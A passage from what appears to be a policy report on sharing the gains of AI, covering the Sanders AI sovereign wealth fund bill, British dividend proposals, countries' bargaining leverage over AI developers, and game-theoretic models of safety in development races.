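FastDemocracy (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

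### Does the payment add up?

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 each for about 340 million people, before the cost of running the fund.

The sum is right if all the money goes to the payments. But the bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses, and any money spent on those would reduce the payments.

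The source of the cash is less clear. The fund would own shares, and the bill doesn't allow payments that would force it to sell them. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic are still losing money, and the big cloud companies are spending more than their operations bring in. The fund could choose to sell shares, but it would then own less of the industry.

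The payments would also rise and fall with share prices. If AI companies lost half their value, $1,030 would become about $515. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The government would have put in no money of its own, but people who relied on the payment would still lose income. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders takes as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

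### What Trump and the developers have offered

Trump raised the idea of public stakes before Sanders introduced his bill. In early June 2026, Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them, though no legal mechanism for doing so existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

Trump was still interested in stakes in AI companies late in the year. When TIME asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" but firmly rejected nationalising the laboratories, TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have loved to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about the legal problems. Semafor later reported that he was weighing one anyway, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

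His model is the Intel deal. In 2025 the government invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker for about 9.9 percent of its shares and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Unlike Intel, which agreed to its deal and got money from it, companies under the Sanders bill would have no choice and would get nothing in return.

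AI developers have also made proposals. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Sanders quotes both companies in his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* as support for the bill, but a company can favour a fund without wanting to give up half its shares. In comments to the news site Axios in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn when people use their models.

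These ideas would pay citizens very different amounts. CoinGape cites reports from July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, and paying out 5 percent of its value each year would give each American about $10. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 3 percent tax on a full year of revenue at that rate would raise about the same amount per American. A fund that held only these small stakes would be mostly symbolic unless the companies grew enormously.

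Other American proposals would raise money from the AI industry without taking ownership. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a tax on major AI companies, with a rate that rises with unemployment, to pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner would take away tax breaks for data centres, according to Leddy, a tax journalist.

### A British dividend

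Britain can't take half of OpenAI, because OpenAI is an American company. The New Statesman argues that Britain can't even start the debate Americans are having about ownership, because it has no AI industry of its own.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which would collect a return when public money, data or infrastructure helps a company make a profit. Access to the electricity grid is one scarce public asset. In July, the energy regulator said that another 315 data-centre projects had applied for connections, and Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. If an earlier connection were worth £200 million to a developer, the state could charge £50 million for it and leave the developer £150 million better off.

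In a later article for Progress, *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne adds that the state should keep a royalty or a stake when companies profit from public data, and should tax exceptional monopoly profits. The fund could pay for a savings account for every young person. He doesn't estimate how much it would raise.

There are rival British plans. In LabourList (2026), Anna Gelderd, another Labour MP, proposes a fund based on public data. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* would have the state build a portfolio of shares in frontier developers. But at Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 1 percent of the company would cost $15 billion, more than twenty times the £500 million the government has put into its Sovereign AI fund. Kendall (2026), in *Prepare or decline*, made a case for producing gains before deciding how to share them. She argued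 on 30 November for much more spending on British AI companies, partly to give the country more leverage.

Byrne supports his plan with a poll of the British public that King's College London published in May 2026. In the poll, 65 percent expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 percent thought society would share them fairly. Byrne doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, and the answers don't show which policy people want. In the United States, the think tank Third Way attributes opposition to data centres to anger and distrust towards large corporations and government. People who distrust both may not want the government to own a half stake in large corporations.

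### Does competition cause these demands?

Neither Sanders nor Byrne bases his argument on competition between developers. Most of the reasons they and others give would still apply if a single company had built the whole industry.

| Ground for a share | Who gives it | Would it apply to a single developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Models learned from the work of millions of people | Sanders, Gelderd | Yes |
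| AI may take people's jobs | Sanders, Casar | Yes, but rivalry may speed up the losses |
| The public provides money, power and data, and takes risks | Byrne | Yes, but rivalry may make states offer more |
| A few people are becoming extremely rich | Sanders | Yes, and probably more strongly |
| A few people control a dangerous technology | Sanders | Yes, though a race adds to the danger |

The argument from collective knowledge doesn't depend on rivalry, because a monopolist would have trained its models on the same books and songs. It also supports a wider claim than Sanders makes, since people all over the world wrote those works but only Americans would receive payments from his fund.

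Competition between AI sellers matters more to the argument about jobs. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year, and only one company sells software that does the same work. It charges $80,000 a year because banks will pay that much, so the employer keeps the clerk. If competition cuts the price to $20,000, the employer has a reason to replace the clerk. Lower prices give buyers a share of the gains, but they can also lead workers to demand a share because their jobs are at risk.

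Sanders's summary puts the combined wealth of the eight richest Americans, all of whom it links to AI, at more than $2.9 trillion. Much of that wealth is in shares. Competition can raise their value because investors pay a lot for shares in a company that might win the race, but if the race stays close, rivals will cut their prices and profits will be lower than investors expected.

The same problem affects the fund. Its $7 trillion is half of what investors think the companies are worth, and that valuation depends on the companies keeping a good part of the gains. If they kept only about 2 percent, as Nordhaus found for past innovators, the fund might be worth far less, but Americans would get more through low prices. A fund also can't fully replace competition. If AI companies earned an extra $100 by overcharging American customers, the public would get back $50 through the fund, and private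 shareholders would keep the other $50.

Competition seems to add to some of these demands without being their main cause. Alaska and Norway created funds from oil revenue without any comparable race.

### How rivalry weakens a demand

Opponents can use the race as an argument against any redistribution. Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square, a news service, that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Competition with China strengthens this argument, because if the United States taxes its developers and China doesn't, investment may fall, China may take the lead, and Americans may end up with half of something much smaller. Trump has cited that competition as a reason not to slow AI development. But he was talking about pace, and his interest in public stakes suggests he doesn't think public ownership would make America lose its lead.

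The critics have a point about investment. The first levy takes no cash, so a company could still buy the same chips the next day, but investors would know that the fund will take half of any start-up that grows large enough. Suppose an investor can put $60 million into a new developer for a stake that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1 billion. The stake is worth $100 million on average, so the investment is attractive. The levy would cut that to $50 million, less than the $60 million invested, so the investor would stay away. The levy might then protect today's leaders from new rivals. The American Action Forum, a think tank, also objects that government directors would slow innovation.

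A tax can avoid much of this harm if it falls only on unusually large profits, as Byrne suggests. Suppose a company invests $100 million, its investors need to earn $10 million a year, and it actually earns $50 million. If the state takes half of the extra $40 million, the company keeps $30 million and the investment is still worthwhile. A token tax applies even to companies that lose money. At 3 percent, it would have cost OpenAI $300 million in the third quarter of 2026, despite the company's large loss. But under Byrne's version, it is hard to decide what counts as an unusual profit in a business where most attempts fail.

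The threat to move abroad is weaker for a company that already has its data centres and staff in the United States. Under the U.S. Senate bill, an AI company that moved its legal home would usually remain American for tax purposes if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers still ran it mainly from the United States and it did a substantial part of its business there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country. It can't stop researchers from leaving to start a company abroad, but that company would need advanced chips, and American export rules limit who can buy them.

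China also has sovereign wealth funds, as Fortune (2026) notes, and its government spends heavily on AI, so it is a poor example of a country that wins by keeping the state out of business. This suggests that a levy's effect on a race depends more on how much money reaches developers than on whether the public owns shares, though it doesn't show that a 50 percent levy would be harmless.

Britain is in a weaker position because it is competing to attract companies based elsewhere. If France offered the developer in Byrne's case an equally early connection for £20 million, Britain could no longer charge £50 million unless it had some other advantage. Byrne himself stresses that Britain needs technology companies to invest there. Countries that want data centres could protect their share by agreeing on a minimum charge, but each would be tempted to undercut it.

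### A referee that owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to protect the company's value. If the Sanders fund were worth $7 trillion, a safety rule that cut the value of every AI company by 10 percent would lower each American's yearly payment by about $100. The rule might still be worth passing, but members of Congress would have to explain the smaller payments to voters.

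The bill contains some protections. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and the commission would have to publish its votes. The president could remove a commissioner only for misconduct or for failing to do the job. The fund couldn't bail out a failing AI company. But Congress would still both spend the fund's money and write the laws that affect its value.

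Trump's approach has fewer protections. CBS News reports that the government has taken stakes in 41 companies during his second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Cato's Tad DeHaven says the administration did this without Congress's approval, and he compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

Nvidia would be an especially awkward holding. The government decides which countries can buy its chips, so officials would know about changes in its sales before other investors did. Trump has said insider trading is one of his concerns.

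Buying stakes one company at a time also gives the government a reason to favour some companies over others. If it owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit from giving OpenAI a contract or clearing OpenAI's model first, and Anthropic would have reason to doubt that it was being treated fairly. The Sanders fund would have little reason to prefer one developer to another, because it would own half of every large American one.

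## What share can other countries demand?

Unlike Americans, voters in Indonesia or Nigeria can't elect a Congress that taxes OpenAI or takes half of its shares, so their governments have to persuade the leaders in AI to share the gains or offer them something in return. Persuasion has so far produced mostly declarations, training places and small amounts of money. The countries that have won more, such as the United Arab Emirates, had something the leaders wanted.

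### What there is to share

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI, to the resources for building it, or to the money it earns. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes what each would involve and what the giver would lose.

The resources for building AI are computing power, data, skilled staff and knowledge of how to train models. Several states could pool their computing power, much as European countries share particle accelerators at CERN, or they could pay for cloud computing for developers in poor countries. A leader gives up more by sharing resources than by any other kind of sharing. Chips are scarce, and every chip lent abroad is one fewer at home. The recipient may also become a competitor or let somebody dangerous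 use the chips. A single resource may be of little use without the others. Chips need engineers, for example, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

Access to finished models costs the giver less. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at 20 percent or more of average income in low-income countries. If serving a subscriber cost $4 a month, a developer that charged $5 in a country where hardly anyone could pay $20 would lose few full-price sales and make a small profit. The main drawbacks are the risk of misuse, the use of computing power that other customers might have paid more for, and buyers in rich countries who pretend to live in poor ones.

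Money is the most flexible form a share can take, since the recipient can spend it on roads or teachers if those matter more than AI. It also carries little security risk. But voters and shareholders are hard to persuade. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 did so in 2023.

Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives for sharing: helping poor countries grow, letting them control their own technology, and serving the leader's foreign policy. These motives can conflict. A government that wants allies may prefer to offer cloud computing, because it can cut off a country that changes sides. A recipient that relied on the service could then be worse off than if it had never accepted. A giver might also forbid the recipient to use a competitor's cloud or build rival models.

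### What countries have asked for and been offered

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the most specific request at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, asking for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capital projects in little more than a day. Even so, there is no clear sign that anyone has pledged money to it.

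The UN has made more progress on giving countries a say. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where Guterres again called for wider access, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Every country can take part. But the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

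The summit in New Delhi ended with a declaration that the world should share the benefits of AI equitably. The United States and China both endorsed it, along with 86 other countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration isn't binding, which probably made it easy to sign. Fortune reports that many people had hoped the summit would help "middle powers" (countries with substantial economies but no frontier AI) to shape the technology. These countries got many investment announcements but few firm commitments.

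In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Governments usually have to ratify such an agreement before it binds them. WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A list of members in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* doesn't include India or any member of the G7, the group of seven large, rich democracies. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year for several billion people, so WAICO's members presumably hope for more later.

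Some of the G7's outside advisers have asked for much stronger promises. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, makes proposals that include binding rights of access to chips, data and models, as well as investment and shared knowledge for poorer countries. It also proposes a joint project to build frontier models, starting with a shared computing centre. These proposals don't commit any government. The United States belongs to the G7, so a binding right of access would restrict the government that is best placed to cut off other countries' access.

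Companies have also made offers. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier developers, set a five-year goal of making AI work for 3.4 billion people whose languages it now handles badly, according to WAM's *Global organisations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The developers would gain customers by meeting this goal, so their promise is more believable than one that would only cost them money.

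There are good reasons to doubt promises that depend on goodwill. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point to medical research, where poor countries have supplied genetic material but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, despite several international agreements. They recommend finding out which countries have the power to insist on a share.

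### What countries can bargain with

A country has leverage if the other side would lose a lot by refusing its demands and couldn't quickly find a substitute. Very few countries have this leverage over the AI industry, and those that do can't always use it.

ASML's chip-making machines give the Netherlands one of the strongest bargaining positions. But the Dutch government has mostly used its control over them to do what Washington asked. It has never let ASML sell the most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it restricted some older ones as well. The Netherlands and the United States could each hurt the other, because the United States needs ASML's machines, while ASML needs American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. AI might eventually weaken the Dutch position by helping engineers elsewhere design a substitute. They would still have to build it,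 and ASML took about two decades to make its latest technology work.

China has used minerals more forcefully. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States responded in part by stopping sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted that ban in July after China agreed to resume shipments. AI could help chemists find replacements for some minerals, but new mines and refineries would take years to open, so this leverage may last longer than a lead in software.

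The Gulf states can bargain with electricity and money. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later the two governments announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to the Emirati company G42. The race strengthens this leverage for now, because developers are spending more than they earn. If AI became very profitable, they could pay for their own data centres and would need Gulf investors much less.

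A country with a large market can also get better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as OpenAI's second-largest market and suggest it could demand access to frontier models and help building its own. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50, and a few months later it offered a year's subscription for free. Google and Perplexity made similar free offers through Indian phone companies. The companies were competing for users, so India's government didn't have to demand anything. But Indians got only a low price, with no ownership or say in decisions. A shortage of computing power could end such offers. If a developer can earn $2 an hour from a chip by serving Indian subscribers and $10 an hour by serving an American bank, it will serve the bank first.

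Governments can ask for more if they buy together. Bioni and colleagues suggest common purchasing rules for all G7 governments, which could require suppliers to let customers move their data to a competitor. A supplier could refuse one small country, but refusing all seven governments at once would be expensive.

A regulator can demand changes in return for letting a company operate. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI returned about four weeks later after giving users more information and control over their data. Such demands work less well when a foreign government retaliates. Canada planned a tax on large digital companies in 2025 and dropped it two days after Trump broke off trade talks. Better AI may also make a ban harder to threaten. Italians could manage without a chatbot for a month, but a country whose hospitals and banks ran on a foreign model would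 seriously harm itself by blocking it.

A domestic model limits what foreign suppliers can charge, just as the free model did for the factory country. Cases where a country's own model clearly won it better terms are hard to find, but China's domestic chips offer a close comparison. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and supporters argued that a ban would only give the market to Huawei. A domestic model gives less protection in direct contests. A bank whose defences run on a model six months behind the attacker's may be worse off than if it had bought foreign protection on bad terms.

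Countries that both superpowers want as a partner can bargain with each by threatening to turn to the other. The Emirati AI company G42 once used Huawei equipment but agreed to remove Chinese technology, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. G42 could offer that concession because it had a real alternative to American technology. If American AI moved far ahead of Chinese AI, a threat to buy from China would no longer worry the US government, and the same would be true in reverse.

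The most extreme form of leverage is a threat to sabotage a rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers can already deter one another this way. If one of them seemed close to gaining control of the world through AI, the others could hack its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nobody is known to have stopped an AI project like this. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. It slowed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it.

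Only a few states could carry out a threat of sabotage, and it is better suited to stopping a rival than to getting a share of the rival's earnings. To get paid, the saboteur would have to convince its rival that the attacks would stop after payment. AI could also weaken the threat by finding intruders faster, or by making training so efficient that a state could hide a project in smaller buildings.

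### Could most countries lose their leverage for good?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks AI could erode most of these advantages at the same time. His *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American developers collect most of the profits and that the economy changes radically. Americans would then have some protection, because their government can tax and regulate the developers. He counts 193 other countries that have no frontier developer and would lack this power.

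Leicht expects the best models to become harder to buy. Developers and the US government have reason to restrict sales in order to prevent distillation and misuse, and to save scarce computing power for American customers. He finds early signs of this in 2026. The first organisations allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos included no foreign companies or governments, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to add some. By late May a small group of American firms had been using the model for two months. The Trump administration later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, which Leicht says effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5.

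A two-month lead might not matter much. Leicht told Reed (2026) in an interview that learning about a better material a few months early makes little difference to a company if its new product takes 24 months to reach customers anyway. But if AI also speeds up design, testing and manufacturing, he thinks the lead could compound, much as it does in Sytsma's model.

Leicht thinks many middle powers will respond in ways that make things worse. Suppose a government tells its car makers to use a domestic AI system that is worse than the American one. Their cars become more expensive than foreign ones, so the government puts a tariff on imported cars. Delivery companies now pay more for vans and ask for protection too. Japan and South Korea protected their industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Leicht doubts that ageing European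 countries could do the same. They might remain comfortable by today's standards but produce little that an AI superpower wants to buy, and so have nothing to bargain with.

His remedy is for middle powers to move closer to the United States while it still needs them. They could offer sites, electricity or money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A country that hosted 5 percent of a developer's computing power on those terms could switch off the electricity if the developer broke its promise. Losing that capacity would be serious while computing power is scarce. But the host would also lose its access and its rent, and the threat would weaken as the chips aged unless the developer kept installing new ones.

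Leicht also wants these countries to specialise in whatever will stay scarce. For the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, that means chips, memory and the machines used to make them. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers who could produce the robots and medicines that AI helps to design. He also recommends Danish-style labour laws, under which companies can dismiss workers easily but the state retrains those workers and pays them generous benefits. He accepts that none of these positions would be permanent, but they would give countries time and money to find the next one.

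If the United States still refused access, the only certain protection would be an allied frontier model. Leicht estimates that Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could build one for about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay adds roughly $100 billion. They could afford this, since it comes to about 0.4 percent of their combined output each year. The four largest American companies now spend that much in about seven months. The project would also need about 3 million advanced chips, mostly from Nvidia, and American coding agents to help write the software. The United States could withhold both, impose tariffs, or stop sharing intelligence about the war in Ukraine. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

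One assumption behind Leicht's conclusion looks weaker than it did in mid-2026. He wrote that Chinese firms seemed to be giving up open-weight releases, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. As long as free models follow the leading ones within months, countries can still get good AI without anyone's permission. His case for a permanent loss of leverage also requires growth to speed up far more than most economists expect. His worry about access is better founded, because the restrictions he describes happened while American AI was only modestly ahead.

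### Does rivalry between the great powers raise the price?

The case against Leicht is that suppliers who compete for clients have to treat them well. If Washington cuts off a country without warning, it pushes that country towards Chinese models and chips, and other customers will notice. The US government already lends to foreign buyers of American AI, though Dennis and colleagues report that its export bank approved only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. Späth's argument that most states need only good-enough AI also supports this case, because many sellers can provide AI of that quality.

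Countries seeking a share can take some encouragement from the Cold War. In 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help Egypt build a dam at Aswan, partly because Egypt was buying weapons from the Soviet bloc. Egypt still got its dam because it could turn to the other superpower, the Soviet Union, which paid for much of it.

A simple auction shows when rivalry helps the country being courted. Suppose a country has a good site for data centres, and giving it to either side would cost the country $1 billion. The United States would pay up to $5 billion for it and China up to $3 billion. If China weren't interested, the Americans could offer slightly more than $1 billion. With China bidding, they have to offer slightly more than $3 billion. The price therefore depends on how much China wants the site and can afford to pay, even though China doesn't get it.

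Now suppose the United States can threaten tariffs that would cost the country $2.5 billion if it chose China. China's $3 billion offer would then be worth only $500 million to the country, less than the cost of giving up the site. The United States could go back to offering slightly more than $1 billion, and the country would gain almost nothing from having a second bidder.

This suggests that rivalry helps the Gulf states and India most. Both superpowers want their business, and these countries have enough money or customers to withstand some pressure. Indonesia and Brazil may gain something too. Both joined WAICO, and a country with ties to both superpowers can ask each to match the other's offer. But the two countries have less to sell than the Emirates, and membership hasn't yet brought them much.

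American allies such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make things that every frontier developer needs, and a race makes those things more valuable. But rivalry stops them from selling freely to the other side, as ASML has found, and they depend on American protection, so a threat to switch sides is hard to believe. They could probably demand a larger share if they acted together, since Washington would find it harder to punish all its main suppliers at once.

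Most poor countries have little that either superpower needs, apart from minerals in some cases and votes at the UN. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the rivalry to concentrate power further in the United States and China, because few other countries can supply AI resources. The rivalry may get a poor country more training places or a cheaper data centre, often on condition that it uses one side's technology. Such a country is likely to gain more from the competition that makes models cheap.

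## What do models predict about safety in a race?

If a race makes developers careless, followers face the danger even if they get no share of the gains. Economists and political scientists have studied this with small mathematical models in which a few developers or states choose how careful to be. Most predict that rivals take more risks than they would if they could agree on a pace. A few predict that competition can lead firms to spend more on safety, or to wait too long before releasing a product. The numbers in the examples here illustrate how each model works and aren't estimates of the real danger.

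### How a follower limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

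Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". A developer with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. It has two options:

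- It can undercut the leader and win, which is worth almost s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).

The follower does better by undercutting the leader if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level, Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest that gives the follower no reason to undercut it. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

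With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the leader chose safety of 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, which is worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.25, the follower would need safety below 0.05 to win, which is worth less to it than the 0.05 it gets by letting the leader win.

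This outcome is bad for both developers. The leader gets 0.25 and the follower 0.05. If both had chosen complete safety, the leader would still have won, and they would have got 1 and 0.2, four times as much each. But the leader can't bring this about alone, because if it chose complete safety, the follower could win with safety of just under 0.8, leaving the leader with about 0.16.

Under this formula, fast diffusion can reduce safety by shrinking the lead. If copying cut the lead in this example from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Lower enmity raises safety, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses this model to study profit-sharing. With the lead still at 0.2, halving enmity to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5.

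### More developers and more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average danger by assuming that each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If µ is 0.6, even the most capable developer would lose if it were completely safe and the least capable one took no precautions.

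When all capabilities are public, the average lead among n developers is µ ÷ (n + 1). If µ is 0.6, the average lead is 0.2 with two developers and 0.1 with five, because a larger group is more likely to include someone close behind the leader. Average safety is therefore half as high with five developers as with two.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 0.8.

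| What developers know | µ = 0.6, two developers | µ = 0.6, five developers | µ = 2, two developers | µ = 2, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 63% | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 78% | 88% | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's | 75% | 88% | 35% | 60% |

Disaster is least likely when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A developer in that position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead, so the cut improves its chance of winning only slightly. A follower that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety to cut to take the lead. Public information is sometimes safer than private information. In the first column, disaster is slightly less likely when all developers know each other's capability than when each knows only its own.

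More developers generally mean more danger, but adding developers can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability. In that case only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.1 percent with two developers to 0.2 percent with five. If all capabilities were public, the chance would rise from 8 to 18 percent.

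Real developers are probably somewhere between the last two rows of the table, because they can test each other's released models but can't see unreleased ones. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the top row came closest to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work.

### If luck helps decide the winner

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to the older model's assumptions that the slightest advantage in score guarantees winning the race and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Their preliminary paper describes a model with two developers in which luck also matters. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

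Suppose enmity is 0.8, both developers have safety of 0.5, and the follower trails by 0.1. In a fully decisive race, the follower loses and gets a payoff of 0.1. By lowering its safety to just under 0.4, it could win for certain and get almost 0.4. But if luck matters so much that the same cut raises its chance of winning only from 45 to 50 percent, its average payoff would fall from 0.28 to 0.25, because the slightly better chance of winning wouldn't make up for the greater danger if it won.

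Luck also changes the effect of information about rivals' capabilities. Developers that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners. Emery and colleagues find that the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In other races, publishing everyone's capabilities usually makes a disaster less likely than leaving each developer to know only its own.

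The lead in AI has changed often, which suggests that luck matters and that more openness about capabilities might make the race safer. But a contest to build the first AGI could be much more decisive than today's contest for customers, and the older warning that such information increases the danger might then apply.

Disasters also become more likely if the loser's system can cause one. Losers tend to be less capable developers, which cut more corners on safety in the hope of winning. When safety depends on everyone's efforts, each developer has a reason to spend less on it and rely on the others.

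### When a follower gambles

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some of his colleagues remained uneasy until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Germany was building a bomb too. But Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's finding that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation.

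*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), also a preliminary paper, uses this case to introduce a model of two states. The states learn more about a technology over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, use a safer but weaker version, or use a powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

The main question is when the follower gambles on a dangerous version, and the answer depends on both enmity and the size of the gap. In a simplified example that shows why, cutting corners creates a 30 percent chance of disaster, being careful creates none, and the payoffs are the same as in the older model.

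| Follower's position | Enmity | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if it cuts corners and avoids disaster | Payoff if careful | Payoff if it cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly close | 0.9 | 5% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Fairly close | 0.3 | 5% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Far behind | 0.9 | 1% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Level with the leader | 0.9 | 50% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The follower cuts corners on safety only in the top row, where it hates to lose and is unlikely to win if it is careful, but has a real chance if it is not. A less hostile follower would rather stay safe and lose. A follower that is far behind has too little to gain from cutting corners, and one that has caught up can compete without doing so. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

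In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the race safer when capabilities are public. Here, by contrast, a hostile follower can be most dangerous when it is somewhat behind, and its gamble may prompt the leader to take more risks too. If China is hostile enough, American chip controls that hold it slightly behind the United States could therefore be more dangerous than no controls at all. Controls that held it far behind might reduce the danger, but they would be harder to maintain.

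Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state uses a cautious version of a weapon, which has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, instead of a powerful version with a 20 percent chance. If researchers halve the powerful version's risk to 10 percent and that persuades the state to switch, the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 percent. If they cut the risk to 1 percent, everyone is safer even after the switch. When enmity is high, the states may already be using the powerful version, so even a modest safety improvement is more likely to help.

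### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In a model of speed and safety by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a disaster that harms everyone can give firms a reason to join a race they wish nobody had started.

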